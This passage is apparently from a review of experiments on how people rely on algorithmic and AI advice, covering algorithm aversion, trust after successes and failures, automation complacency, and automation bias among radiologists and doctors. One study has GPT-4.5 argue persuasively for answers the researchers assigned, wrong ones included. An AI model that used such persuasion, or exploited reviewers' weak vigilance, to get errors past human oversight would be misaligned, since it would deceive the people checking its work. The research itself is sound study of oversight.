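Other kinds of similarity may not increase trust. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, had 600 people choose repeatedly among ten boxes that paid different amounts on average. In the second half of the experiment, most of them received advice from an algorithm. They were no more likely to follow it when it was about as willing to try new boxes as they were, but they were more likely to follow it when it experimented less than they did, possibly because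 they took its consistency as a sign of expertise. These results don't contradict Pescetelli and Yeung's, because people saw the payouts of the boxes they chose and the similarity was in strategy rather than in particular answers. They do suggest that a system with consistent answers may seem more expert than it is.

### What judges learn from the advice itself

People can also pick up an advisor's way of estimating, which changes the answers they give before seeing new advice. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, asked 189 students to estimate distances between European capitals. The students made ten estimates alone and then twenty more, either with advice from earlier participants or without any. In those twenty, the advised students' initial estimates, made before they saw the advice for each distance, were off by 47% on average,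 compared with 70% for students without advice. Seeing the advice reduced their error to 43%. By this calculation, about 83% of the total reduction in error came from what they had learned from earlier advice.

These averages probably exaggerate the typical benefit, since a few very poor estimators can affect them a lot. Between the two phases, 64% of the students who received advice improved, compared with 55% of those who received none.

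What people learn also depends on the advisor. In a second experiment, 132 students estimated the weights of objects such as a hammer and an umbrella. Some received advice from the best, middle or worst of 61 earlier participants and knew the advisor's rank. Those with the best or middle advisor made much better first estimates than students without advice. Those with the worst advisor made first estimates that were neither much better nor significantly worse.

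This learning makes an advisor's influence harder to measure. A student who has adopted the advisor's sense of scale makes a first estimate that is closer to the next piece of advice. If she still moves half the distance to the advice, her weight of advice is 0.5 as before, although the advisor now influences both her first and her revised estimate. She will also agree with the advisor more often, and if she treats that agreement as independent evidence that the advisor is good, she is counting the earlier advice twice.

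### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers have also studied whether people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, according to *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), participants watched an algorithm make forecasts and then decided whether to let it forecast for them. They preferred to make the forecasts themselves or leave the task to another person, even after seeing that the algorithm was more accurate than both.

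A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a machine's error disappoints them more than the same error by a person. Gill and colleagues cite two later experiments that fit this explanation. In Prahl and Van Swol's experiment, a round of poor advice reduced the weight people gave to an algorithm much more than the weight they gave to a human expert. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes found a similar difference in financial forecasting.

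An error by the advisor can also make people doubt themselves. Gill and colleagues describe work by Chong and colleagues in which inaccurate advice from an algorithm reduced people's confidence in both the algorithm and their own ability. Someone who loses confidence in both may keep relying on the algorithm about as much as before.

In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They called this "algorithm appreciation", the opposite of algorithm aversion. Leffrang and colleagues note that this preference weakens among experts and when people compare the algorithm with their own estimates.

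The two results could be reconciled if people favour algorithms until they see them make mistakes. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, report two preregistered studies that count against this explanation. They planned to test whether people would accept an algorithm's advice more readily if it were combined with a person's. Participants received feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect, which should have made them averse to its advice. Instead, they gave more weight to identical advice if they believed an algorithm had produced at least part of it.

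So seeing an algorithm make mistakes is not enough to make people averse to it, at least when they are adjusting their own estimates. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants may have reacted differently because they were asked whether to hand over the whole task. A reviewer who can correct an AI's output is more like Darrah and colleagues' participants.

Both terms compare an algorithm with a human advisor, so they don't describe whether reliance is rising or falling, or whether it is too high. A judge may prefer algorithms to people and still give both too little weight.

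### Reliance from one decision to the next

To find out how reliance changes, researchers have to follow the same people through a series of decisions. Leffrang and colleagues asked 87 people, recruited online, to forecast a river's water level ten times to decide how high to stack sandbags. After each forecast, participants saw another, supposedly from an algorithm for one group and from a human expert for the other, and could revise their own. They then learned the true water level. Both groups received the same advice. The first piece was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good.

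The researchers expected people to turn away from the algorithm after its bad first forecast, but between the first and second rounds, the change in the weight of advice differed by only about 0.01 between the groups. This is weak evidence against aversion because the margin of error was about ±0.27. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight of the algorithm's advice increased by 0.28 more than the weight of the expert's, or by 0.32 after adjusting for people's initial expectations. That is a large difference after eight good forecasts, given that the average weight was only 0.36. This estimate is also imprecise, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.6.

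Everyone in this experiment saw the bad forecast, so there is no way to tell how much they would have relied on the advice without it. The interface also showed the advisor's average error over 34 periods, which may have convinced people that the first forecast was an exception.

Gill and colleagues followed people for longer, through 50 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors. Of their 176 participants, 88 received advice from an algorithm while playing against someone without advice. In each round, the advised player made a choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and either kept her choice or switched. She could then tell from the result how both options would have done. The advice was only slightly useful. Always following it would have raised her chance of winning a round from 31% to 35% and lowered her chance of losing from 35% to 31%.

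Players who saw more winning recommendations in the first five rounds later rejected less of the advice that contradicted their own choice (correlation −0.29). The correlation between losing recommendations in those rounds and later rejection was only 0.14, which was not statistically significant, but it reached 0.31 when the researchers counted the first 20 rounds. The association with reliance therefore appeared sooner for successes than for failures. Players may have been responding to the algorithm's later successes rather than to a lasting first impression, because an algorithm that predicted an opponent well in the early rounds probably continued to do so.

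The reactions from one round to the next are better evidence, because the result of any single round is largely luck. This table shows how often players rejected the advice in the following round:

| Player's final choice | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the advice | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Different from the advice | 55% | 56% | 39% |

Among players whose choice had matched the advice, a win reduced the rejection rate by 7 percentage points compared with a draw, and a loss raised it by 5. Reliance therefore responded about as strongly to success as to failure. Players judged themselves more leniently than the algorithm. After rejecting its advice, they were as likely to reject it again following a draw as following a win.

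Average reliance hardly changed during the game, with players rejecting 34% of recommendations in the first 25 rounds and 37% in the last 25. Because the advice won only slightly more often than it lost, the reactions to wins and losses may have largely cancelled out. Players also differed widely. The half who rejected advice less often rejected 20% of it, the other half rejected 51%, and the gap widened during the game. A manager who tracked only a team's average acceptance rate could miss a similar split, with some reviewers questioning the AI less and others ignoring it more.

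### How far these results apply to oversight

The experiments show that reliance can rise after good advice and fall after bad advice within a single session. Gill and colleagues also list six earlier studies in which people relied more on algorithms after seeing them make accurate predictions. It is less certain how fast reliance changes outside the laboratory. Gill and colleagues cite one field study in which store managers kept their initial attitude to an algorithm even after it had led to good results.

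Whether failures have a stronger effect than successes probably depends on what people expect. Rock-Paper-Scissors players expect to lose about a third of their rounds, so a loss surprises them no more than a win. Someone reviewing a system that is right 98% of the time will find an error much more surprising than a success, so each error she notices should lower her trust more than a success raises it.

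None of these experiments reproduced a reviewer's situation. Participants were mostly students or online workers, and the tasks were short, from ten flood forecasts to a few hundred judgments about dots. Most participants who gave repeated answers learned the outcome immediately, which reviewers often don't. Estimating a distance or choosing between two boxes also takes much less effort than checking a program or a long report.

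In the dot, flood and Rock-Paper-Scissors experiments, people also had to answer before they saw the advice. Even those who trusted the advisor completely had to form their own judgment first, whereas a reviewer at work can skip that step.

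## Experiments that vary an AI advisor's track record

A language model can argue for its answer, which the advisors in the experiments on dots, floods and Rock-Paper-Scissors did not do. A good argument might persuade people to trust it despite a bad record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people talked to an advisor that had so far been right every time, half the time or never.

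### Five conversations with one advisor

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two options, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half of them right. One asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its size on day 10. (The answer is day 9, and the other option was day 5.)

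Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" by text message, for up to five minutes per question. The advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. They warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, it agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and it was right for about half the participants. The main measure was how often participants switched to its answer.

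In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of them switched if the advisor had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had never been right. The difference between the always-right and never-right groups was statistically significant, but the evidence for the smaller differences between the half-right group and the other two was mixed. A good record also made false arguments very effective. Of the 24 people whose previously perfect advisor argued for a wrong answer, 96% switched.

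The 61% who switched are harder to explain. Each participant felt unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% of people would have switched by chance. But these participants had just seen the advisor get all four answers wrong. Under Laplace's rule, they should have given it a 17% chance of being right the next time. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so they had noticed the poor record, yet most of them still gave in to its arguments.

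### What happens without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never learned the right answers. Experiment 3 assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. It also made the last question harder for the advisor, by using the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The advisor therefore always argued for a wrong answer, against people who were 95% confident on average. This table shows how many switched in the fifth conversation:

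| Last question | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Participant confident and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

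Without feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference in either experiment. People did resist some of the false arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, they switched answers in 83% of disagreements with the advisor that was always right and in 53% of disagreements with the one that was always wrong. But resisting one false argument did not make them warier of the next. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

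For the first four conversations, Jones and colleagues chose four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The accurate advisor agreed with her two right answers and disputed the two wrong ones, and the inaccurate advisor did the reverse. Both advisors therefore agreed with half of her confident answers, so, unlike Pescetelli and Yeung's participants, she could learn nothing from how often her advisor agreed with them.

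The result without feedback applies best to work where people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In this experiment, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A reviewer whose confident judgments are usually right would have more evidence for judging the AI's advice.

Experiment 3 also compared conversations with a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. People switched 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% after a hint. When they received feedback, a good record raised switching after hints from 6% to 25%. By the researchers' main measure, this effect was not significantly smaller than the effect in conversations. People may therefore learn that a source tends to be right without building any rapport with it.

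Across the first three experiments, students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but students who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade.

### Whether trust can only fall

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". If they are right, a run of successes does little to make reviewers careless, because people rely heavily on the AI from the start.

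In Experiment 4, 263 people recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them received feedback. In the first conversation, before anyone knew the advisor's record, people who disagreed with the AI switched answers 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. After the AI had given four right answers, 90% switched, but the increase was not statistically significant.

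A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisors. In the last conversation, 90% of participants switched to the AI's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to tell apart. Human advisors may have gained less from a good record because they argued badly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a true answer, compared with 5% for the AI.

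Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, also found that students gave more weight to ChatGPT's estimates than to other students' when judging how much of a news article a person had written.

Other results in the four experiments suggest that trust can also grow. In Experiment 1, the share of people who switched to the accurate advisor's answer rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth, while the share who switched to the inaccurate advisor's answer fell from 56% to 35%. The rise is weak evidence by itself, because the accurate advisor disagreed with only about 20 people in each conversation, so the increase amounts to about three people.

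The planned test in Experiment 4 was also biased against finding that trust grows, as Jones and colleagues point out. The advisor was defending a true answer, which is easier, in 80% of the first conversations counted but in only about half of the last ones. Jones and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, in which the starting point was only the group whose advisor was equally likely to defend a true or a false answer in the first conversation. The rate of switching to the AI's answer then rose from 74% to 90%, which was just significant. In a third comparison, which used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the advisor's answer was true, the rise narrowly missed significance.

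Experiment 3 offers a better comparison, although the comparison was not one of the planned tests. Without feedback, 44% of people switched in the last conversation. With feedback, 67% switched if the advisor had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Confirmed successes raised switching by 23 percentage points, and confirmed failures lowered it by the same amount. Each of the two feedback groups had about 50 people, so either change is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the rise could come from self-doubt, since the feedback also showed people that two of their four confident answers were wrong.

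Trust probably seemed unable to grow in the other experiments because it was already high. In Experiment 2, 89% of people switched answers without any feedback, so even a perfect record for the advisor could not have added much. When people had good reason to keep their own answer, four confirmed successes made them much more willing to switch.

These figures come from students and online workers who earned nothing extra for being right. They had five short conversations in one sitting, so the experiments can't show how reliance changes over months of use.

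### Early and late successes

An AI advisor that gets its first four answers right also makes a first impression. Tolmeijer and colleagues asked in the title of a 2021 paper whether an intelligent system gets a "second chance for a first impression". In the financial-advice experiment described earlier, early good advice won over more clients than later good advice did.

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, separated the number of successes from their order. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the responses of 810, leaving out the fastest and slowest. Each person saw 24 records of eight outcomes, which were successes or failures, and decided after each record whether to count on the next outcome being a success. All three groups saw the same records, but the researchers told one group that they came from AI models predicting share prices, another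 that they came from human forecasters and a third that they came from dice.

The number of successes had a large effect. People in the AI group counted on another success 56 percentage points more often after a record of mostly successes than after the same record with successes and failures swapped. The difference was 61 points for human forecasters and 30 for dice.

The order of successes hardly mattered. Two of the records show what was at stake:

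| Record (S = success, F = failure) | Trust under the simple learning rule | Laplace's estimate of another success |
|---|---|---|
| S F S F S S S S | 0.55 | 70% |
| S S S S F S F S | 0.43 | 70% |

The learning rule, starting from 0.5, predicts that people will trust the AI more if its streak comes last. Laplace's rule predicts no difference, because both records contain six successes. On average, people in the AI group responded almost equally to late and early successes. In a more detailed analysis, a late streak made them slightly less willing to count on another success, the opposite of the learning rule's prediction.

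First impressions had little chance to form in this experiment because people saw all eight outcomes at once. They also had no work of their own to check. In practice, order can affect even a reviewer who weighs every outcome equally, because she may stop checking after early successes and never count the later failures.

In a further round, participants learned how well their own guesses had turned out, then chose between an AI's record and a human's. The researchers had arranged the outcomes so that typical guesses turned out well for some people and badly for others. In the AI group, 65% of people in the favourable condition chose the AI again, compared with 47% in the unfavourable one. People may therefore credit or blame a source for results that were due to luck.

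### Beliefs that do not move

An average response to feedback can hide people who don't visibly respond at all. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten items in each task. On every item, people saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

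In 67.3% of the 7,200 cases, the reported belief did not change. Averaged over all cases, beliefs moved about half as far as those of an ideal learner who updates by the rules of probability. When the reported belief did change, it moved about 95% as far as the ideal learner's. The usual description of people as cautious learners may therefore combine many cases of no change with fewer changes of roughly the right size. However, the 95% figure is partly the result of excluding the cases with no change, and Biswas and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that people learn almost perfectly.

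People changed their reports more often when the outcome was further from what they expected. But some never changed their report across all 30 items, even though their feedback was just as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by about 30 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. Among the others, the average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

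A person may learn from an AI's answer even if the trust she reports doesn't change. Suppose she thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. One more success should raise her estimate to 82%, while one failure should lower it to 73%. If she rounds to the nearest 5, she still reports 80% after the success but reports 75% after the failure. Small increases can still add up, and five successes in a row would raise her unrounded estimate to 87%.

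Jones and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Participants in their Experiment 2 reported that the accurate advisor had made fewer mistakes than the inaccurate one, but they followed both equally often.

### Quiz teams that relied too little

Experienced people who want to win may use AI advice much better than students with nothing at stake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in two tournaments. The players formed nine teams, and before each round every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. Nobody told them how good the systems were, so they had to judge from what they saw during play.

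On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and an AI picked at random was right 59% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, more than the 78% they would have scored by always picking a correct AI when there was one.

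Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Teams that were wrong at first failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases, and teams that were right at first gave up their answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. Both rates were very low, partly because many of the decisions were easy. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in one, and adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time.

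Teams did much worse when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one, failing to switch 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues count this as under-reliance, because the teams ignored correct advice. It could equally count as over-reliance on the AI that agreed with them, so these cases are weak evidence that the teams were too suspicious of AI. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time.

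The teams' reliance on AI also mostly improved with experience. When their two AIs disagreed and one was right, the teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. They also came to rely more on correct answers, which blind trust could explain, but it can't explain the better choices between AIs.

Another type of question required teams to trust an AI before seeing its answer. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt the question to answer it, and a wrong interruption cost the team points. Teams could "mute" an AI to stop it from answering for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of their decisions to mute came later than the best possible moment and 18% came too early. The early decisions missed the best moment by more, almost ten questions on average in a round of twenty.

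Gor and colleagues defined the best moment to mute the AI using knowledge of every future answer. A team without that knowledge has to see some mistakes before it can tell that an AI is unreliable, so even a team that reasoned perfectly would often mute it after that moment. Late muting is therefore not necessarily a sign of over-reliance. The same delay affects anyone who lets an AI agent act without approval and watches for errors afterwards.

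Unlike many reviewers, these teams knew the subject, committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, discussed each decision with teammates, and quickly learned how well their AIs were doing. Their low error rates show that people can rely on AI well under such conditions, but are little evidence of how a reviewer would do working alone through a long queue without feedback.

### When following the AI is sound inference

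Rastogi and colleagues (2022) attributed people's reliance on an AI's mistaken advice to "anchoring bias", a tendency to stay too close to a starting point. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) objects that if researchers make an AI look better than it is, people who then follow its mistakes may be reasoning correctly from misleading evidence.

In the first experiment, as Collins describes it, online workers used an AI's help to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples that matched that figure. Its accuracy on the later questions would have been about 66%, but the researchers lowered it to 58% by reversing eight of its 36 predictions. Workers who had more time to decide disagreed with the reversed predictions more often, which the researchers took as a sign of weaker anchoring.

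Collins argues that the workers had good reason to follow the AI, because they were given a clear statement of its accuracy and examples that confirmed it. Estimating the AI's accuracy with Laplace's rule supports his argument. About 13 right answers out of 15 give an estimate of 82%. Even if the workers had then learned the outcomes of all 36 later predictions, 21 of which were right, their estimate would have fallen only to 66%.

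The same argument applies to part of Jones and colleagues' results. In Experiment 3, two-thirds of the people whose advisor had always been right gave up a correct answer on its advice. By Laplace's rule, an advisor with four successes and no failures has an 83% chance of being right the next time. People were 95% confident in their own answer, which would justify ignoring the advisor, but answers given with such high confidence were right only 55% of the time. Someone who knew this should have sided with the advisor, which would have had about an 80% chance of being right in a disagreement. Switching was reasonable, but it failed because the researchers had made sure the advisor was wrong.

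The objection can't explain why 61% of people in Experiment 1 followed an advisor they had just seen fail four times out of four. Sound inference also requires people to consider how the examples were chosen. If a company shows customers only its AI's successes, a bad system would produce the same demonstration as a good one, so the demonstration should not change anyone's estimate of the system's quality. Buyers watching a sales demonstration have reason to suspect such selection, though the workers in the 2022 study had none.

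An error that gets past a reviewer does the same damage whether or not she reasoned well, but how she reasoned affects what might help her. Collins notes that in the study's second experiment, every condition that made workers follow fewer wrong recommendations also made them follow fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A reviewer with misleading evidence about an AI needs better evidence, because more suspicion alone would lead her to reject good advice as well as bad.

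## Experiments in which a reliable system starts to fail

Pilots and control-room operators supervise automated systems that usually work. They have to notice when one makes a mistake, often while they are busy with something else. To study this, researchers let people get used to a system and then watch what happens when it fails. More recently, they have done the same with doctors who receive AI advice.

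### Watching automation while busy with other work

Aviation researchers call one cause of missed failures "complacency". NASA's coding manual for incident reports defined it as self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because they wrongly assume a system is working properly. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured its effects with a simulated flight task. Participants kept a moving target centred and managed fuel levels while a computer monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. The computer missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

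An earlier report on this research, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives details for 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In the constant group, the computer caught 14 of them in every block for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the variable group, the number it caught alternated between 9 and 14 from block to block.

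The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group caught significantly more of the computer's misses in every later block. Its catch rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The researchers then switched the automation off for the last two of the 12 blocks. The constant group improved but did not reach the variable group's level.

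Neither rare errors nor fatigue can explain this gap, because the computer missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block in both groups, and both groups worked for the same length of time. Learned trust is also a poor explanation. People whose computer missed 7 malfunctions in every block had much less reason to trust it than people whose computer missed 2, but their catch rates did not differ significantly. Each of these subgroups had only a handful of people, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

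Parasuraman and colleagues borrow the psychologist Ellen Langer's explanation that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. This process is closer to habituation than to trust based on a good record. If the explanation is right, a system with a high but steady error rate could also make its supervisors inattentive.

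The task also gave participants who had stopped watching few signs that the computer was failing. When a participant overlooked a malfunction, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds and no message appeared.

Complacency also seems to require competing work. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A programmer who approves an AI agent's changes between her own tasks may therefore be more prone to complacency than someone who only reviews. But checking a program takes much longer than glancing at a gauge, so full-time code reviewers may not do as well as full-time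 gauge watchers.

### The first failure after a faultless run

The computer in the flight task failed in every block, so no participant had seen a perfect record. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied what happens when a system fails for the first time.

In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault set off the alarm, they had to find its cause and order the right repair. If they ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red. Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault, and they could check the diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a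 repair.

The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The students with the aid still did better overall. They ordered the right repair for nearly all of the first 18 faults and roughly 98% of all 19, while those without it were right about 91% of the time in both cases. The aid prevented about 1.6 mistakes per student on the early faults and added about 0.36 on the last, so it was worth having unless the last mistake did more than four or five times as much harm as an ordinary one. It might do that much harm in a real control room, since a wrong diagnosis that everyone believes could go uncorrected for longer.

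Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had on earlier faults. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it were "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that they went through the steps of the check without taking in what the readings showed.

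A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this idea by stopping the simulation as soon as students had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asking what they had seen. Of the 11 students who followed the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the real flow was much lower. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar gaps in their memory.

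Logs of a reviewer's activity can therefore be misleading. A company that records whether reviewers opened each file before approving a change would have counted these students as careful.

### Does a longer run of successes make people less careful?

The second experiment also tested directly whether a longer run of successes matters. Manzey and colleagues assigned students at random to see either 5 or 20 right diagnoses in a row before the critical wrong one. Half the students in each condition had also seen the aid fail once, at the very start. This table shows how many followed the critical wrong diagnosis:

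| | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

The longer run made no significant difference. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 successes than after 5, the opposite of what would be expected if repeated successes built trust. The sample was small, so the data are also compatible with an increase of around 10 percentage points.

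The experiment might have missed a real effect for at least two reasons. First, the aid had also been right throughout training, so even the "5" group began with a longer perfect record than its name suggests. By Laplace's rule, most of the drop in expected errors comes within the first few successes, and all the students were past that point. Second, the "20" group had practised on 15 more faults, which may have made them better at spotting a wrong diagnosis.

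One early failure had a much clearer effect. Of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail before, 2 followed the critical wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The students who had seen a failure also checked more thoroughly throughout, opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group. Everyone had heard that the aid was imperfect, so seeing it fail evidently had an effect beyond that of the warning. This result is one reason to include failures in training.

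After one wrong diagnosis early on, students' trust ratings fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, compared with 9 and 11 under the two learning rules described earlier. Yet the students kept checking almost everything even as their trust returned. Someone who surveyed them late in the experiment would have found their trust largely restored and might have wrongly concluded that they had become careless again.

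Trust returns much faster in other settings. *How Can I Trust You?* reports on simulated drives in which the automation failed early. Drivers' trust fell after the first failure but was rising again ten seconds after the second one ended. Drivers can continuously see whether the car is steering correctly, whereas the students learned nothing new about the aid until the next fault.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

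The students in these experiments had learned their task only hours or days before. Experienced professionals might be harder to mislead, and Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. "Automation bias" means letting an automated recommendation replace one's own examination of the evidence. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a standard category for how suspicious it looked. A supposed AI system suggested a category, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions in advance. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

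The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right, as figures in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) show:

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These differences are very large, but they overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. The radiologists had a suggestion in both cases, so the differences also include any help from correct suggestions. Without suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist might have categorised only 60% of the mammograms correctly. Correct suggestions would then have added 20 points, and wrong ones would have subtracted 40.

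The study also cannot show that the early successes caused the errors. Every radiologist saw the ten right suggestions first, and no comparison group started without them or saw mistakes among them. The radiologists might have followed the wrong suggestions just as often if the system had no track record. Most people in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed an AI advisor from the first conversation. Sánchez treats results from single simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing.

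Experience seems to give some protection against wrong AI advice, though it is unclear how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% normal without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% normal both times. But the figures for each level of experience come from just 30 readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still misjudged more than half of the cases that the AI got wrong.

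How much this matters in a clinic depends on how often the AI is wrong. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening with 105,934 women in Sweden. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Readers may also have followed some wrong suggestions, but the benefit of the right ones was larger.

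### Doctors whose AI gets steadily worse

An AI system can also deteriorate gradually, for instance when a hospital's patients or equipment change. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. In fact, it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then in 60%, 50% and finally none.

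Participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They relied on the AI too little at first, since they would have scored 90% by always following it. When the AI got worse, they were more accurate than it was, but less accurate than people who worked without it.

Half the participants used answer-first review, recording a classification before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly over the four blocks. Tired participants or harder recordings would have made the first answers worse too, so the decline came from the advice.

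The experiment gives no sign that answering before seeing the AI's answer protected people from accepting wrong advice. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, people who answered first were right, and so rejected the advice, 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. The difference of 12.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about ±14, so answering first may have done no harm.

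Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. After the AI had been wrong ten times in a row, participants' average trust in it had fallen only from 3.4 to 3.0, the neutral point on a five-point scale.

Nobody told participants the right answers during the task, but those who answered first could have noticed how often the AI disagreed with them. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone. By the formula for agreement given earlier, she should disagree with the AI in about three of the first ten cases and in seven or eight of the last ten. If the AI really were 96% accurate, the chance of seven or more disagreements in ten cases would be less than 1%, so the last ten cases should have given her strong evidence that something was wrong.

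She might still have blamed herself. If the AI is 96% accurate and she is right 75% of the time, she will be right in only 11% of their disagreements. Deferring to the AI is therefore reasonable, as Collins argued about an earlier experiment, until they disagree too often for the 96% figure to be believable. A doctor who considers each case separately may never notice this, because each disagreement looks like another of her own mistakes.

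Schlicker and colleagues offer a similar explanation, suggesting that participants questioned their own judgment rather than the AI's. In the group that answered first, people's confidence in their first answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block.

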